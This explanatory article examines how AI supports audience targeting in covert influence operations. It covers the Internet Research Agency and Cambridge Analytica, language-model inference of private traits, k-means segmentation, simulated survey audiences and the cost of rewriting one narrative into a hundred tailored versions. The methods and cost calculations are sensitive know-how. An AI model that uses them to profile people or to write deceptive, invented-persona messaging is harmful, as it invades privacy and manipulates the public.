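# How AI Is Used to Target Audiences in Influence Operations, and Whether It Works

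## Influence operations and audience targeting before generative AI

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape what a public believes or does while hiding who started it, who pays for it, or that the participants are working together. For example, a property developer might hire a dozen strangers to join a neighbourhood forum, pose as residents and praise a planned tower block. Governments run similar operations on foreign and domestic publics, as do some political parties and companies. The content may be true or false, but the concealment distinguishes these operations from advertising and open diplomacy.

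Influence operations rarely send the same message to a whole country, and the terms for how they divide their audience come from marketing. A segment is a group of people whom the sender treats alike because they share one or more traits, such as a supermarket's customers who buy nappies. Tailoring means writing a message to suit a segment, as when a gym advertises the same membership to students as cheap and to pensioners as good for the joints. Personalisation uses facts about one individual, as when a bookshop emails a customer about the sequel to a novel she bought. Microtargeting means using several traits at once to choose which message a person receives, as when a garden centre pays a social network to show a lawnmower advert only to homeowners over forty who live nearby and follow gardening pages. Tailoring and microtargeting can be used separately, since a sender can post six versions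 of a message without choosing who sees each one, or microtarget people with a single untailored text.

A large language model is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text to write, translate, classify and converse. ChatGPT, which runs on one, was released at the end of 2022. In the decade before that, influence operators relied on paid staff, conventional software and social networks' advertising tools. A Russian company that wrote to Americans under false identities and a British company that sold psychological profiles of American voters show how far operators got with these methods.

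### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) began work in St Petersburg in mid-2013. Its staff posed online as ordinary citizens, first for Russian and Ukrainian audiences and then for American ones. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Vladimir Putin, financed it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* that the IRA interfered in that election at the Kremlin's direction.

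The committee's account of life in the office relies largely on leaked documents and a handful of former employees who had talked to reporters. These accounts are anecdotal but agree well with one another. In 2015 an estimated 400 people worked 12-hour shifts in nearly 40 rooms. One of them, Ludmila Savchuk, had to produce five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments in a shift, and managers penalised anyone who missed a quota or copied old posts. DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, who analysed the platforms' data at the committee's request, report in *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* that the IRA employed and trained more than a thousand people. That total presumably includes everyone who ever worked there. The department for the United States, which staff at times called the "translator project", had more than eighty employees by July 2016, according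 to *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of February 2018.

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was funded through a wider programme called Project Lakhta. Prosecutors put the programme's monthly budget at over $1.25 million in September 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* (2018), a complaint against its chief accountant, lists spending of about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. These sums include work on Russian, Ukrainian and European audiences, so the American operation cost less. Facebook counted only about $100,000 of IRA spending on adverts over two years. Over a somewhat longer period, IRA staff published some 61,500 Facebook posts and 116,000 Instagram posts, which were free to publish but took a lot of labour to write.

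DiResta and colleagues sorted this output into three broad groups, aimed at Black Americans, the political left and the political right. Of 81 Facebook pages, 30 addressed Black Americans. Other ethnic and religious groups, including Muslims, got one or two, and there were also pages for Texans, Southerners, veterans and LGBT people. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also concluded that race was the IRA's preferred subject, since over 66 percent of its Facebook adverts contained a term related to race. Researchers at Oxford University and the network-analysis firm Graphika, working from the same data, found that the IRA had divided Americans into interest groups. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New report on Russian disinformation, prepared for the Senate* (2018), they also found that the effort shifted over time and peaked around debates and party conventions.

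Most posts on a given page had no political message. They flattered the group and built a following, and the operators posted political messages among them. On "Army of Jesus", a page with over 216,000 followers, they published devotional lines through late October 2016. On 1 November they claimed that Hillary Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day they returned to devotional posts.

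The IRA's posts about Syria are the clearest example of tailoring. DiResta and colleagues counted over three thousand of them on Facebook and Instagram. Moscow's position was that Bashar al-Assad was the legitimate president and that the United States should stay out. For left-leaning readers, the IRA's writers argued against war, using pictures of Syrian mothers and children and blaming American air strikes. They showed Black readers some of the same pictures but argued that the United States should deal with its own problems first, such as those in Flint, Michigan. They told right-leaning readers that withdrawal would stop the flow of refugees, and in one post with many veterans' hashtags they called ISIS the real enemy. Each version needed a writer who knew what its readers already cared about.

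The IRA could target paid adverts using the categories into which Facebook had already sorted its users, so it did not have to identify those people itself. Of the 3,519 adverts in the data, 1,852 selected people by interest, 808 of those by place as well, and 122 by sex. One set in the autumn of 2016 targeted Pennsylvanians aged 18 to 65 whose interests included Donald Trump's candidacy and whose job title was coal miner. It was shown 1,225 times, drew 77 clicks and cost 876 roubles, or about $13.

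The Internet Research Agency (IRA) needed paid staff to work out what to say to the audiences it targeted. Two former employees told *The Guardian* that a writer might earn around 45,000 roubles a month (roughly $700), while writers in the English-language section could earn up to 65,000. Another recalled that the Facebook department paid double and admitted people only after testing their English, their knowledge of the finer points of American politics and their hostility to the United States. Staff studied tens of thousands of comments by American internet users to learn how they argued. In June 2014, two employees toured nine states, from California to New York, to gather intelligence. The U.S. Department of Justice also alleged that shifts followed American time zones, that managers circulated lists of American holidays, and that employees posing as Americans learned from a Texas activist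 to focus on "purple states", where either party can win.

To add Germans or Brazilians, an operation would have had to do all of this again with different recruits. But staff who had learned American politics could evidently serve several American audiences, though not all at once. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who studied the IRA's tweets, noticed that the left-wing accounts would be busy one hour and the right-wing accounts the next, as though managers were moving a limited workforce between them. The staff also made mistakes when imitating Americans. One post on Syria for Black readers included the word "rediculous", and "Army of Jesus" advised its followers, "Never hold on anything tighter than you holding unto God!"

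### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica's main resource was data, rather than staff as at the IRA. It was the brand name of SCL Elections, a political consultancy. Alexander Nix was its director, and its customers included American election campaigns. The firm promoted psychological microtargeting, which means scoring every voter's personality and then showing each voter the advert that suits it. In its marketing material, the firm boasted of "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans."

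Part of Cambridge Analytica's data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 300,000 people used his Facebook app, which contained a personality quiz and also collected data about their Facebook friends unless those friends had restricted such sharing. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on up to 87 million people. Kogan used the quiz answers and records of what people had "liked" to model the personalities of users and their friends. His company then sold Cambridge Analytica results for about 30 million American voters. The firm matched them by name, date of birth and place to the voter files and consumer records it already held. It then computed further scores for partisanship and other leanings, and used the scores to find clusters of similar people to whom a campaign might advertise.

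Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized the firm's computers and tried to reconstruct what it had done. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the ICO (2020) reported that the claim of 5,000 data points looked exaggerated. The firm held about 50 items from voter files and about 500 from consumer databases on each of some 160 million people, and one larger file had 3,000 items on 100 million people. It also had ten-item personality inventories on 30 million people. It used standard methods from free software libraries, and the regulator found no sign of proprietary technology. The predictions had some success with people whose data had been used to build the models, but the regulator thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff also doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses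 were telling the public.

The ICO suspected that some of the data was used in political campaigning, including in the 2016 US presidential election, but could not determine from the digital evidence which of Kogan's data, if any, was used in any particular part of a campaign. It ruled out that the dataset was used in the Brexit referendum, because the data Kogan had passed on was about American voters.

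The letter undercuts the firm's marketing claims but doesn't settle whether the adverts worked. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected at the time that the letter was limited in scope and that supporters of Brexit were presenting it as an exoneration. Several senior figures had refused interviews, and some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged. More fundamentally, a data-protection regulator investigates how a company handled personal records, not whether it persuaded anyone. Elizabeth Denham, the Commissioner, had conceded in an earlier report that it may never be known whether anyone was unknowingly influenced to vote a certain way. The Society for Computers and Law's *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018) reproduced the passage.

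### What held human operators back

Labour was the main constraint on the IRA's work in St Petersburg. Many of its fake local-news accounts on Twitter posted links automatically, dozens of times a day, but software could not yet sustain an argument, so people ran the personas that talked with Americans. The repetitive patterns of older fake-account farms also helped researchers and platforms detect them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026).

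A language model can write the fifth version of a post as easily as the first, and in many languages. Labour and language are therefore the limits that AI could most plausibly remove. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a Graphika study of operations that use AI, found that production had become faster and larger in scale. Researchers had also expected the campaigns to become more sophisticated.

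It is less clear whether a model can supply cultural knowledge. Models are trained on plenty of text by Texans, Baptists and feminists, and can imitate how they write. Whether a model can identify what a particular town is angry about this week, or which phrases would mark the writer as an outsider, depends on how recent and local its material is.

Data is even harder to replace. The IRA used Facebook's data, while Cambridge Analytica bought what it could and got more through Kogan's app. A language model does not come with records on named voters, though it may be able to estimate some traits from what people post. It does not come with followers either. The IRA spent years gaining them, apparently by trial and error. As DiResta and colleagues read the data, the "Army of Jesus" account on Instagram started with jokes about Kermit the Frog, switched to *The Simpsons*, and turned to religion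 only after 915 posts. They allow that Facebook may have attributed the early posts to the wrong account. Faster writing would have let the account try more jokes, which would have helped somewhat, but it would still have had to attract an audience.

### Three separate claims

Public statements about AI and influence operations tend to combine several claims. In August 2025, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, spoke of an ability to "develop and deliver at an efficiency, at a speed, at a scale" without precedent, which combines a claim about developing messages with one about delivering them. Axios, which carried the remark in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), also claimed that generative AI is making foreign disinformation far more effective. DiResta (2026) is more careful in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, writing that AI can increase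 the quantity and quality of such campaigns but that questions remain about whether they influence public opinion.

AI is said to make targeting cheaper, so that an operation can write for many segments with fewer people or less money. Testing this claim requires comparing output, staffing and prices with and without AI. As a rough baseline, the Internet Research Agency (IRA) had just over eighty staff targeting one country in one language.

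The claim about reach is that tailored messages get to the people they were written for. Large audience totals do not establish this. Facebook estimated that IRA content reached 126 million of its users, but the platforms gave DiResta and colleagues no record of how people had come to follow a page. The total therefore cannot show how many of the people who saw the Texan pages were Texans.

The claim about persuasion is that a message fitted to a person's traits changes their attitudes or behaviour more than a general message would. Testing this requires showing the general message to a comparable group and measuring the attitudes or behaviour of both groups. The IRA's counts of likes and clicks are no substitute for that comparison. Evidence that an operation cost little also leaves the other two questions unanswered. The adverts for Pennsylvania's coal miners cost $13, and there is no record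 of whether they changed any miner's views.

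## How models infer traits and sort a public into segments

Facebook had already sorted its users into categories that staff at the Internet Research Agency (IRA) could aim adverts at. An operator without such categories has to rely on trait inference, which means estimating people's nationality, beliefs or other characteristics from what they write, like or follow. Ten years ago this took a statistician and a large sample of people whose traits were already known. A language model can now attempt it from a page of someone's comments.

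### From records to scores

Operators start with whatever records they can get. Posts, likes and follows show what a person talks about and pays attention to. Voter files give names, addresses and, in some American states, the party a voter registered with. Published census tables describe neighbourhoods rather than individuals, so an operator can only use them to assign a person the typical age or income for the area. The later steps are much the same whether the records are Facebook likes, Malaysian voter data or the material behind the Chinese company GoLaxy's profiles of public figures.

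Statistical models work on numbers, so the records first have to become a table. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) did this with Facebook Likes in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. Their table had a row for each of 58,466 American volunteers and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held 1 if that person had liked that thing and 0 if not. The average person had liked 170 things, so nearly every cell was 0. The researchers then shrank the table with singular value decomposition, which replaces columns that tend to go together with a few summary columns, called components. If fans of one country singer also tend to like a second singer and a brand of pickup truck, a single component can stand for all three. For most traits, the researchers kept 100 components.

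The next step turns a person's components into a score. For a trait with two values, such as Democrat or Republican, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* that a person has the trait:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_1 C_1 + \dots + \beta_{100} C_{100})}}$$

Each *C* is one of the person's components, and each β is a weight for how strongly that component indicates the trait. The researchers fitted the weights using people whose traits were already known. They fitted them on nine-tenths of the sample and tested them on the remaining tenth, then rotated until every tenth had served as the test.

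Given one Democrat and one Republican picked at random, this method could tell which was which 85% of the time. Journalists and marketers often repeat that figure, which is easy to misread as the share of individuals the model labels correctly. Labelling one person is harder than choosing between two. On the same measure, where guessing gets 50%, the model reached 95% for telling Black from white Americans, 93% for sex, 82% for telling Christians from Muslims and 60% for whether a person's parents had stayed together until that person was 21.

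Personality was harder to predict, which matters for Cambridge Analytica's sales pitch. The correlation between predicted and measured openness to experience was 0.43, and most other personality traits came out lower. This was partly because the questionnaire was unreliable. People who took the openness test twice got scores that correlated at only 0.50. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five main personality traits. Even a correlation of 0.40 leaves 84% of the variation between people unexplained. Income is about as predictable as personality. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.43 using Likes and status updates, and up to 0.49 after adding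 demographic facts.

Most of the useful signals were indirect. Fewer than 5% of the users whom Kosinski and colleagues had labelled as gay were linked to explicitly gay groups, so the model relied on weaker but more popular Likes, such as Britney Spears. The link between a Like and a trait holds only for the population from which the model learned it. The researchers had political views for 9,752 people and intelligence scores for 1,350, all of them American. An operator looking for liberals in Kenya would have needed a new sample of Kenyans who had stated their politics, and another sample for each further trait.

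### From scores to segments

An operator with scores can define segments by rule, such as everyone under forty whose probability of being conservative is above 0.7. This works when the operator already knows which groups to address. The operator can instead use clustering to find groups of similar people in the data, as Cambridge Analytica did with its voter scores.

The best-known method is k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*, and the algorithm places that many centres among the people. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

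$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in S_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here *S*ⱼ is one of the groups, *x* is one member's list of scores, and μ is the group's average. The method squares each person's distance from their group's average and adds up the results.

Suppose six people have scores from 0 to 10 for religious commitment and for trust in government. Three are religious and distrustful, at (9, 1), (8, 2) and (10, 3). The other three are less religious and more trusting, at (2, 8), (1, 9) and (3, 7). If all six are treated as one group, their squared distances from its centre add up to 135.5. If they are split into these two groups, with centres at (9, 2) and (2, 8), the squared distances from each person to their own group's centre add up to 8.

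K-means returns *k* groups whether or not the public divides that way, and real publics rarely divide so neatly. The result also depends on units. If one column holds income in dollars and another holds trust from 0 to 10, income will almost entirely determine the groups unless the analyst rescales it. The groups also come without names, so someone still has to work out what the members of each group have in common and what might influence them.

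### Reading traits from raw text

Labelled samples were the expensive part of the older method. An operator can avoid needing them by giving a language model someone's comments and asking it to infer the person's traits. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Comments can also reveal nationality. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) discusses a comment that mentions traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall crowded before Maghrib (the sunset prayer) and paying 28 for karak tea and snacks. The writer never names a country, but the details point to Qatar.

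Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The researchers read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could infer about eight traits, producing 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of those labels, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%), followed by place of birth (92.7%), relationship status (91.5%), current location (86.2%), age (78.3%), occupation (71.6%), education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). The smallest model in Meta's Llama 2 family scored 51% overall.

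These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, who could also have been wrong. They also cover only people who had revealed something about themselves. The researchers could fill in only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible labels (eight traits for each of 520 people), even though they had picked forums where people tend to reveal such things. The study therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 could correctly infer a random Reddit user's income 62.5% of the time, but it does show a large saving in labour. The human labelling took about 112 hours, and the researchers estimate that the models needed a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time.

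After commercial software deleted the place names it detected, along with dates, organisations and other details, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right, down from 86%. The software left slang and mentions of local habits in the text.

Models infer broad categories more accurately than narrow ones. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) gave four models 50 tweets from each user and asked them to infer the user's occupation and interests. GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek identified broad occupational groups about equally well, and both did worse on narrower groups. A campaign that wants to reach coal miners, rather than manual workers in general, needs the narrower groups.

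### Political alignment from everyday conversation

The trait most relevant to influence operations is usually political alignment, which people often leave out of their posts. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can infer it anyway. Its first data source was Debate.org, where users argued for or against propositions and could state their party on their profiles. The data included 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats, who had written 22,265 arguments in 23 categories, from politics to music.

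Their second source was Reddit, where users do not state a party. The researchers took people whose comments had earned approval in one of two partisan forums, r/Conservative or r/democrats, and labelled them Republican or Democrat. To check the labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments and guessed the writers' parties. Their individual guesses matched the labels 85% of the time, and their majority vote matched 92% of the time. They then collected up to 100 recent comments from each user, threw out those from the two source forums, and combined each user's comments within each remaining forum into a single text. This left 993 Republicans and 999 Democrats.

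The researchers gave the texts one at a time to GPT-4o and to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Each model had to name a party and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the answers with F1, averaged over both parties. For Republicans, F1 combines the share of people labelled Republican who are Republicans with the share of Republicans who get that label. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5.

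The models could infer little from a single text. GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. GPT-4o did no better than guessing on the texts where its stated confidence was lowest, but scored above 0.8 where it was highest. So the researchers kept only each user's highest-confidence texts and took a majority vote among them. On non-political texts from Reddit, this raised GPT-4o's score from 0.606 per text to 0.799 per user. The gain on Debate.org was smaller, to 0.685. With political texts, the user scores were 0.829 and 0.750.

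On Debate.org, arguments about religion predicted a user's party almost as well as arguments about politics, with a score of 0.742, followed by science (0.698) and health (0.687). Sports, music, fashion and films were less predictive. Prediction worked better for topics whose vocabulary was closer to that of politics and for topics where more participants also discussed politics.

The researchers also found that the texts GPT-4o classified most confidently contained openly political words, such as "tax", "abortion" and "climate", and cultural ones, such as "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". "Penny", "foods" and "car" carried almost no signal. Democrats used "Taylor Swift" more than Republicans did, so a simple word count could have picked up that difference. But both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, which suggests that GPT-4o drew on how people used a word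 as well as on whether they used it. Some posts in the supposedly general forums may have been political, but after software filtered out anything that resembled political talk, the scores per user were still 0.670 on Debate.org and 0.722 on Reddit.

Lee and colleagues describe the language models as significantly better than older classifiers, but the difference was small on single non-political texts. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.619, against 0.612 for the best classifier trained on that site's users. On Reddit, Llama did worse than the best trained classifier. GPT-4o's lead was clearer when the researchers pooled each user's texts. The bigger change for an operator is probably that neither language model needed training on users labelled as Republicans or Democrats.

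Everyone in the study was a declared or active partisan writing in English about American life. The sample included no independents and few people without strong views. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

### When most of the flagged people are wrong

Both of those samples were about half Republican and half Democrat. Many segments an operator might want are much rarer, so a classifier that looks accurate on a balanced sample can be wrong about most of the people it assigns to them.

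Take a trait that 5% of people hold, such as belief in a particular conspiracy theory, and a classifier with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of holders whom it correctly flags, and specificity is the share of non-holders whom it correctly leaves alone. In a town of 100,000 people, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the trait | 4,250 | 750 | 5,000 |
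| Do not hold it | 14,250 | 80,750 | 95,000 |
| Total | 18,500 | 81,500 | 100,000 |

Of the 18,500 people flagged, 4,250 hold the trait, or about 23%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the town:

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.05}{0.85 \times 0.05 + 0.15 \times 0.95} \approx 0.23$$

The town has nineteen people without the trait for every one who has it, so wrongly flagging 15% of those without it yields more false matches than there are people the operator was looking for. If half the town had the trait, about 85% of the people flagged by the same classifier would have it.

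Kosinski and colleagues labelled 4.3% of the men in their sample as gay, and their model ranked a gay man above a straight one in 88% of pairs. That is a strong result, but because the trait was so rare, a list of the men the model flagged could still consist mostly of straight men.

An operator can require a higher score before flagging anyone. If that cut sensitivity to 50% and raised specificity to 97%, about 47% of the flagged people would hold the trait, but the segment would miss half of all holders. In the original list, 23% of people hold the trait, more than four times the share in the town, which may be good enough for a cheap advert. How much the wrongly flagged people matter depends on whether the message does harm when it reaches them.

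### Simulated audiences

Once an operator knows who belongs to a segment, a language model can also help decide what to write for it, because the model can answer questions as a given type of person would. An operator could describe a few hundred imaginary Texan veterans to the model, ask how each would react to several drafts, and choose the one they like best before any real person sees it.

The idea comes from social science. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, took real respondents from American surveys and turned each one's details into a short first-person backstory, covering such things as race, sex, age, ideology and party. They then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, continue the text. They named the method silicon sampling. GPT-3 had learned from the internet, whose users are not a cross-section of voters, so the researchers took the mix of backstories from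 a representative survey:

$$P(\text{vote}) = \sum_{b} P(\text{vote} \mid b)\, P(b)$$

The model supplies the first term, the chance that a person with backstory *b* votes a certain way, and the survey supplies the second, how common such people are.

In one test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as real partisans had done. Human judges thought that people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. In another test, GPT-3 simulated survey respondents by completing a sentence about how each had voted for president. In the simulated sample, 39.1% voted for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with 40.4% of the actual respondents, and 43.2% voted for Donald Trump in 2016, compared with 47.7%. Across three elections, GPT-3's answer matched the individual respondent's vote in 85% to 89% of cases.

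However, the backstories included party affiliation, which makes a vote easy to guess. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans and between 74% and 82% for weak ones, but for independents in 2020 it was 53%, barely better than chance. The simulation would therefore be less reliable for an operation trying to win over undecided voters than for one trying to anger committed partisans.

The word-list test cost $29. Argyle and colleagues warned that models with this ability could help someone "target human groups for misinformation, manipulation, fraud, and so forth".

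Predicting how people will vote is different from predicting how they will react to a message. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) tested whether GPT-4 could predict reactions, using 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated people who saw each version of the material, and the researchers compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers did, and this held for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training ended. But GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects. The correlations were lower in a second set of 15 megastudies, which are experiments that test many interventions at once.

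Results with real clicks have been worse. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a test on thousands of experiments that showed readers different headlines for the same news story. The predictions of GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, recovered only 39% of the real difference between headlines. Since one simulation exaggerated the effects and another understated them, an operator without data from real readers could not tell which way to correct.

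Dividing a simulated audience into segments can make forecasts less accurate. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a comparison by Maiorano in which a panel of ten simulated personas ranked headlines less accurately than a single simulated generic reader. The same review describes simulated customers who voiced half as much resistance as real people who had declined to buy, and a small model, trained on shoppers' click records, that predicted their next actions better than much larger models without that training. Records of real behaviour evidently still help, but a covert operation may find them hard to get.

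### Where simulated opinion departs from real opinion

A simulated public can match a poll's totals even if its members don't resemble the real respondents. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared whole sets of answers, up to 100 from each person, in two American surveys. They found the most similar simulated respondent for each real one, then divided the typical worst-case distance by the same distance between real people. A ratio of 1 would mean that the simulated sample was as good as a second human sample.

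All six models in the main test scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A crude program that drew each answer independently from the real totals did better in both surveys. More capable models, including GPT-5.4, came closer to the crude program or beat it in some settings. None beat a standard statistical model that also reproduced the relationships between pairs of answers. These relationships matter for targeting because segments are combinations of views. A message for religious environmentalists needs a simulated audience that includes such people, with their other opinions in roughly the right proportions.

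*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports a similar distortion. Simulated Americans were more polarised than real ones, and members of the same party were too alike, so an operator who relied on them would be writing for an exaggerated version of the real audience.

Outside the United States, the simulations depend heavily on the name of the country. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) used two small open-weight models to simulate respondents to 42 European Social Survey questions in 30 countries. When the backstory included only sex and age, one model's country averages had almost no correlation with the real ones (median −0.03). Adding the name of the country raised the median correlation to 0.52. Adding education, income, political identity and other details did not consistently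 improve the results, and some of these details made them worse.

Within each country, the simulated answers barely correlated with those of the real people behind the backstories. The median correlation was at most 0.028, compared with 0.210 for a simple regression on five demographic facts. An operator estimating a country's average opinion would have done better to average the survey results of neighbouring countries, which gave less than a third of the language model's error.

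Small changes in wording could also reverse the results. When the prompt gave an answer scale in bare numbers, the model ranked countries in the wrong order on 11 of the 42 questions. One of the worst cases was the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, where the correlation was −0.82. Labeling the ends of the scale in words removed most of these reversals. Both models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and larger ones might do better.

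Errors also vary between groups within a country. In a study of Singapore by Tan and colleagues, summarised in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. Local knowledge is another weak point. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that nearly all simulated residents claimed to know neighbourhoods that half of the real residents knew nothing about. The simulations could still usefully rank new survey questions, but the paper warned against using them for questions on ideology, especially where local politics differs from national politics. An operation trying to find out what divides a particular town would need reliable answers to such questions.

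### Language and thin data

Accuracy is harder to establish in other languages. The trait-inference tests by Staab and Lee used English-language forums, so their figures do not apply to people writing in Tagalog or Amharic. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit that used a Lithuanian survey, identifies two obstacles for simulated respondents. The model has learned mostly from English, and a translated questionnaire may not measure the same thing as the original. However, Wang, whose own prompts were all in English, notes an earlier test in which the language of the prompt made no difference to the quality of survey predictions.

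The amount of text or data per person makes a clearer difference. Kosinski and colleagues found that a single Like allowed a guess slightly better than chance, and that each additional Like improved accuracy by less than the one before. Lee and colleagues also scored GPT-4o on only a fifth of the Reddit texts, to compare it fairly with the trained classifiers. Its score on each non-political text stayed at 0.606, but its score per user fell from 0.799 to 0.689, presumably because there were fewer texts to pool for each user. An operator would therefore know least about people who rarely post, who are the majority.

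Richer information helps in simulation too. Wang cites work by Park and colleagues, who built simulated individuals from real people's interviews or survey answers. The simulations reproduced a person's answers 82% to 86% as consistently as the person did when asked again two weeks later, but each one required interviewing or surveying that person first.

Entire countries can also have too few usable posts. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a test of political leanings in language models, collected 108,125 posts by 216 politicians in 27 countries and machine-translated those not in English. It used k-means to select 100 posts for each political bloc in each country. The study dropped Ethiopia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Tunisia because too few posts remained after it removed reposts, links and uncontroversial material.

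## How generative models rewrite one narrative for many groups, and what it costs

Once an operator has divided the public into segments, each segment needs its own text. The Internet Research Agency (IRA) had staff write a different argument about Syria for each group of Americans. A language model can produce such versions from a single original. This rewriting takes several skills, and a model that translates accurately may still sound nothing like a local.

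### Five kinds of rewriting

Suppose a town council makes this announcement: "From 3 March, the number 14 bus will run every 20 minutes between Hill Estate, the hospital and the station. A single ticket will cost £2."

Translation carries the meaning into another language. Anyone who reads both languages can check it by comparing the two texts.

Local references and idiom make a text sound as though it came from its readers' area. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, a US government career guide, describes "localizers" who do this for companies, making products seem to come from the country where they are sold. Localizers have to know the culture as well as both languages. For example, a bus is a *camión* in Mexico and a *guagua* in the Canary Islands, but *camión* means a lorry in Spain and *guagua* means a baby in Chile.

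Changing the ideological frame means making a different argument from the same facts. Left-leaning readers might read that the 14 bus serves people who cannot afford a car, and right-leaning readers that it gets people to work without a costly new road. A moral appeal is narrower and rests on one value, such as fairness to residents of an estate who have waited years for a bus.

Changing the reading level changes sentence length and how much the reader needs to know already. A version for young children might read: "A new bus starts on 3 March. It stops at the hospital."

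The writer can also change who seems to be speaking. "I finish at the hospital at ten, and from March I can get home without a taxi" sounds like a nurse. This is ordinary publicity if the council is quoting a real nurse, but it deceives readers if an operator invented her, even though the bus is real.

Most rewrites combine several of these changes:

| Audience | Text |
|---|---|
| Pensioners | "No more changing buses in the rain to see the doctor. From 3 March the 14 goes straight from Hill Estate to the hospital, every 20 minutes, for £2." |
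| Shopkeepers | "From 3 March the 14 will bring customers from Hill Estate to the shops by the station every 20 minutes. They'll pay £2, and none of them will need a parking space." |
| Students worried about the climate | "Skip the lift from your parents. From 3 March the 14 runs from Hill Estate to the station every 20 minutes for £2, and a full bus keeps forty cars off the road." |

All the versions keep the date, the frequency and the fare. Each also adds something the council never announced, such as the change of buses or the forty cars. Language models also add plausible details like these, so someone has to compare each version with the original.

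A model can also reword a message without tailoring it to any audience. In what researchers call CopyPasta campaigns, many accounts post identical text. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) studies the AI equivalent, in which accounts post different paraphrases of one message.

### What a hundred versions cost

One story in 20 languages and 5 framings makes 100 versions. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than an English word. For a story of about 500 words, the calculation below allows 1,500 tokens of input per version, to cover the original and the instructions, and 1,000 tokens of output. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, gives $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model. The cost in dollars is:

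$$100 \times \frac{1{,}500 \times 8 + 1{,}000 \times 40}{1{,}000{,}000} = 5.20$$

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement gives the same two prices for its leading model. The hundred versions would cost less than 7 cents with GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model that costs $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens. Many models also work through a problem in text before they answer, and companies bill that text as output. An extra 4,000 tokens of this text per version would add $16 to the bill for GPT-6.2 Astra.

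At an assumed two hours per framing, a writer doing the same work by hand would need 10 hours to produce five framings in English. At an assumed two hours per translation, translating them into 19 other languages would take 190 hours. In May 2025 the median American writer earned $36.98 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors*, and the median translator earned $28.93. At those rates, the writing would cost $370 and the translation $5,497.

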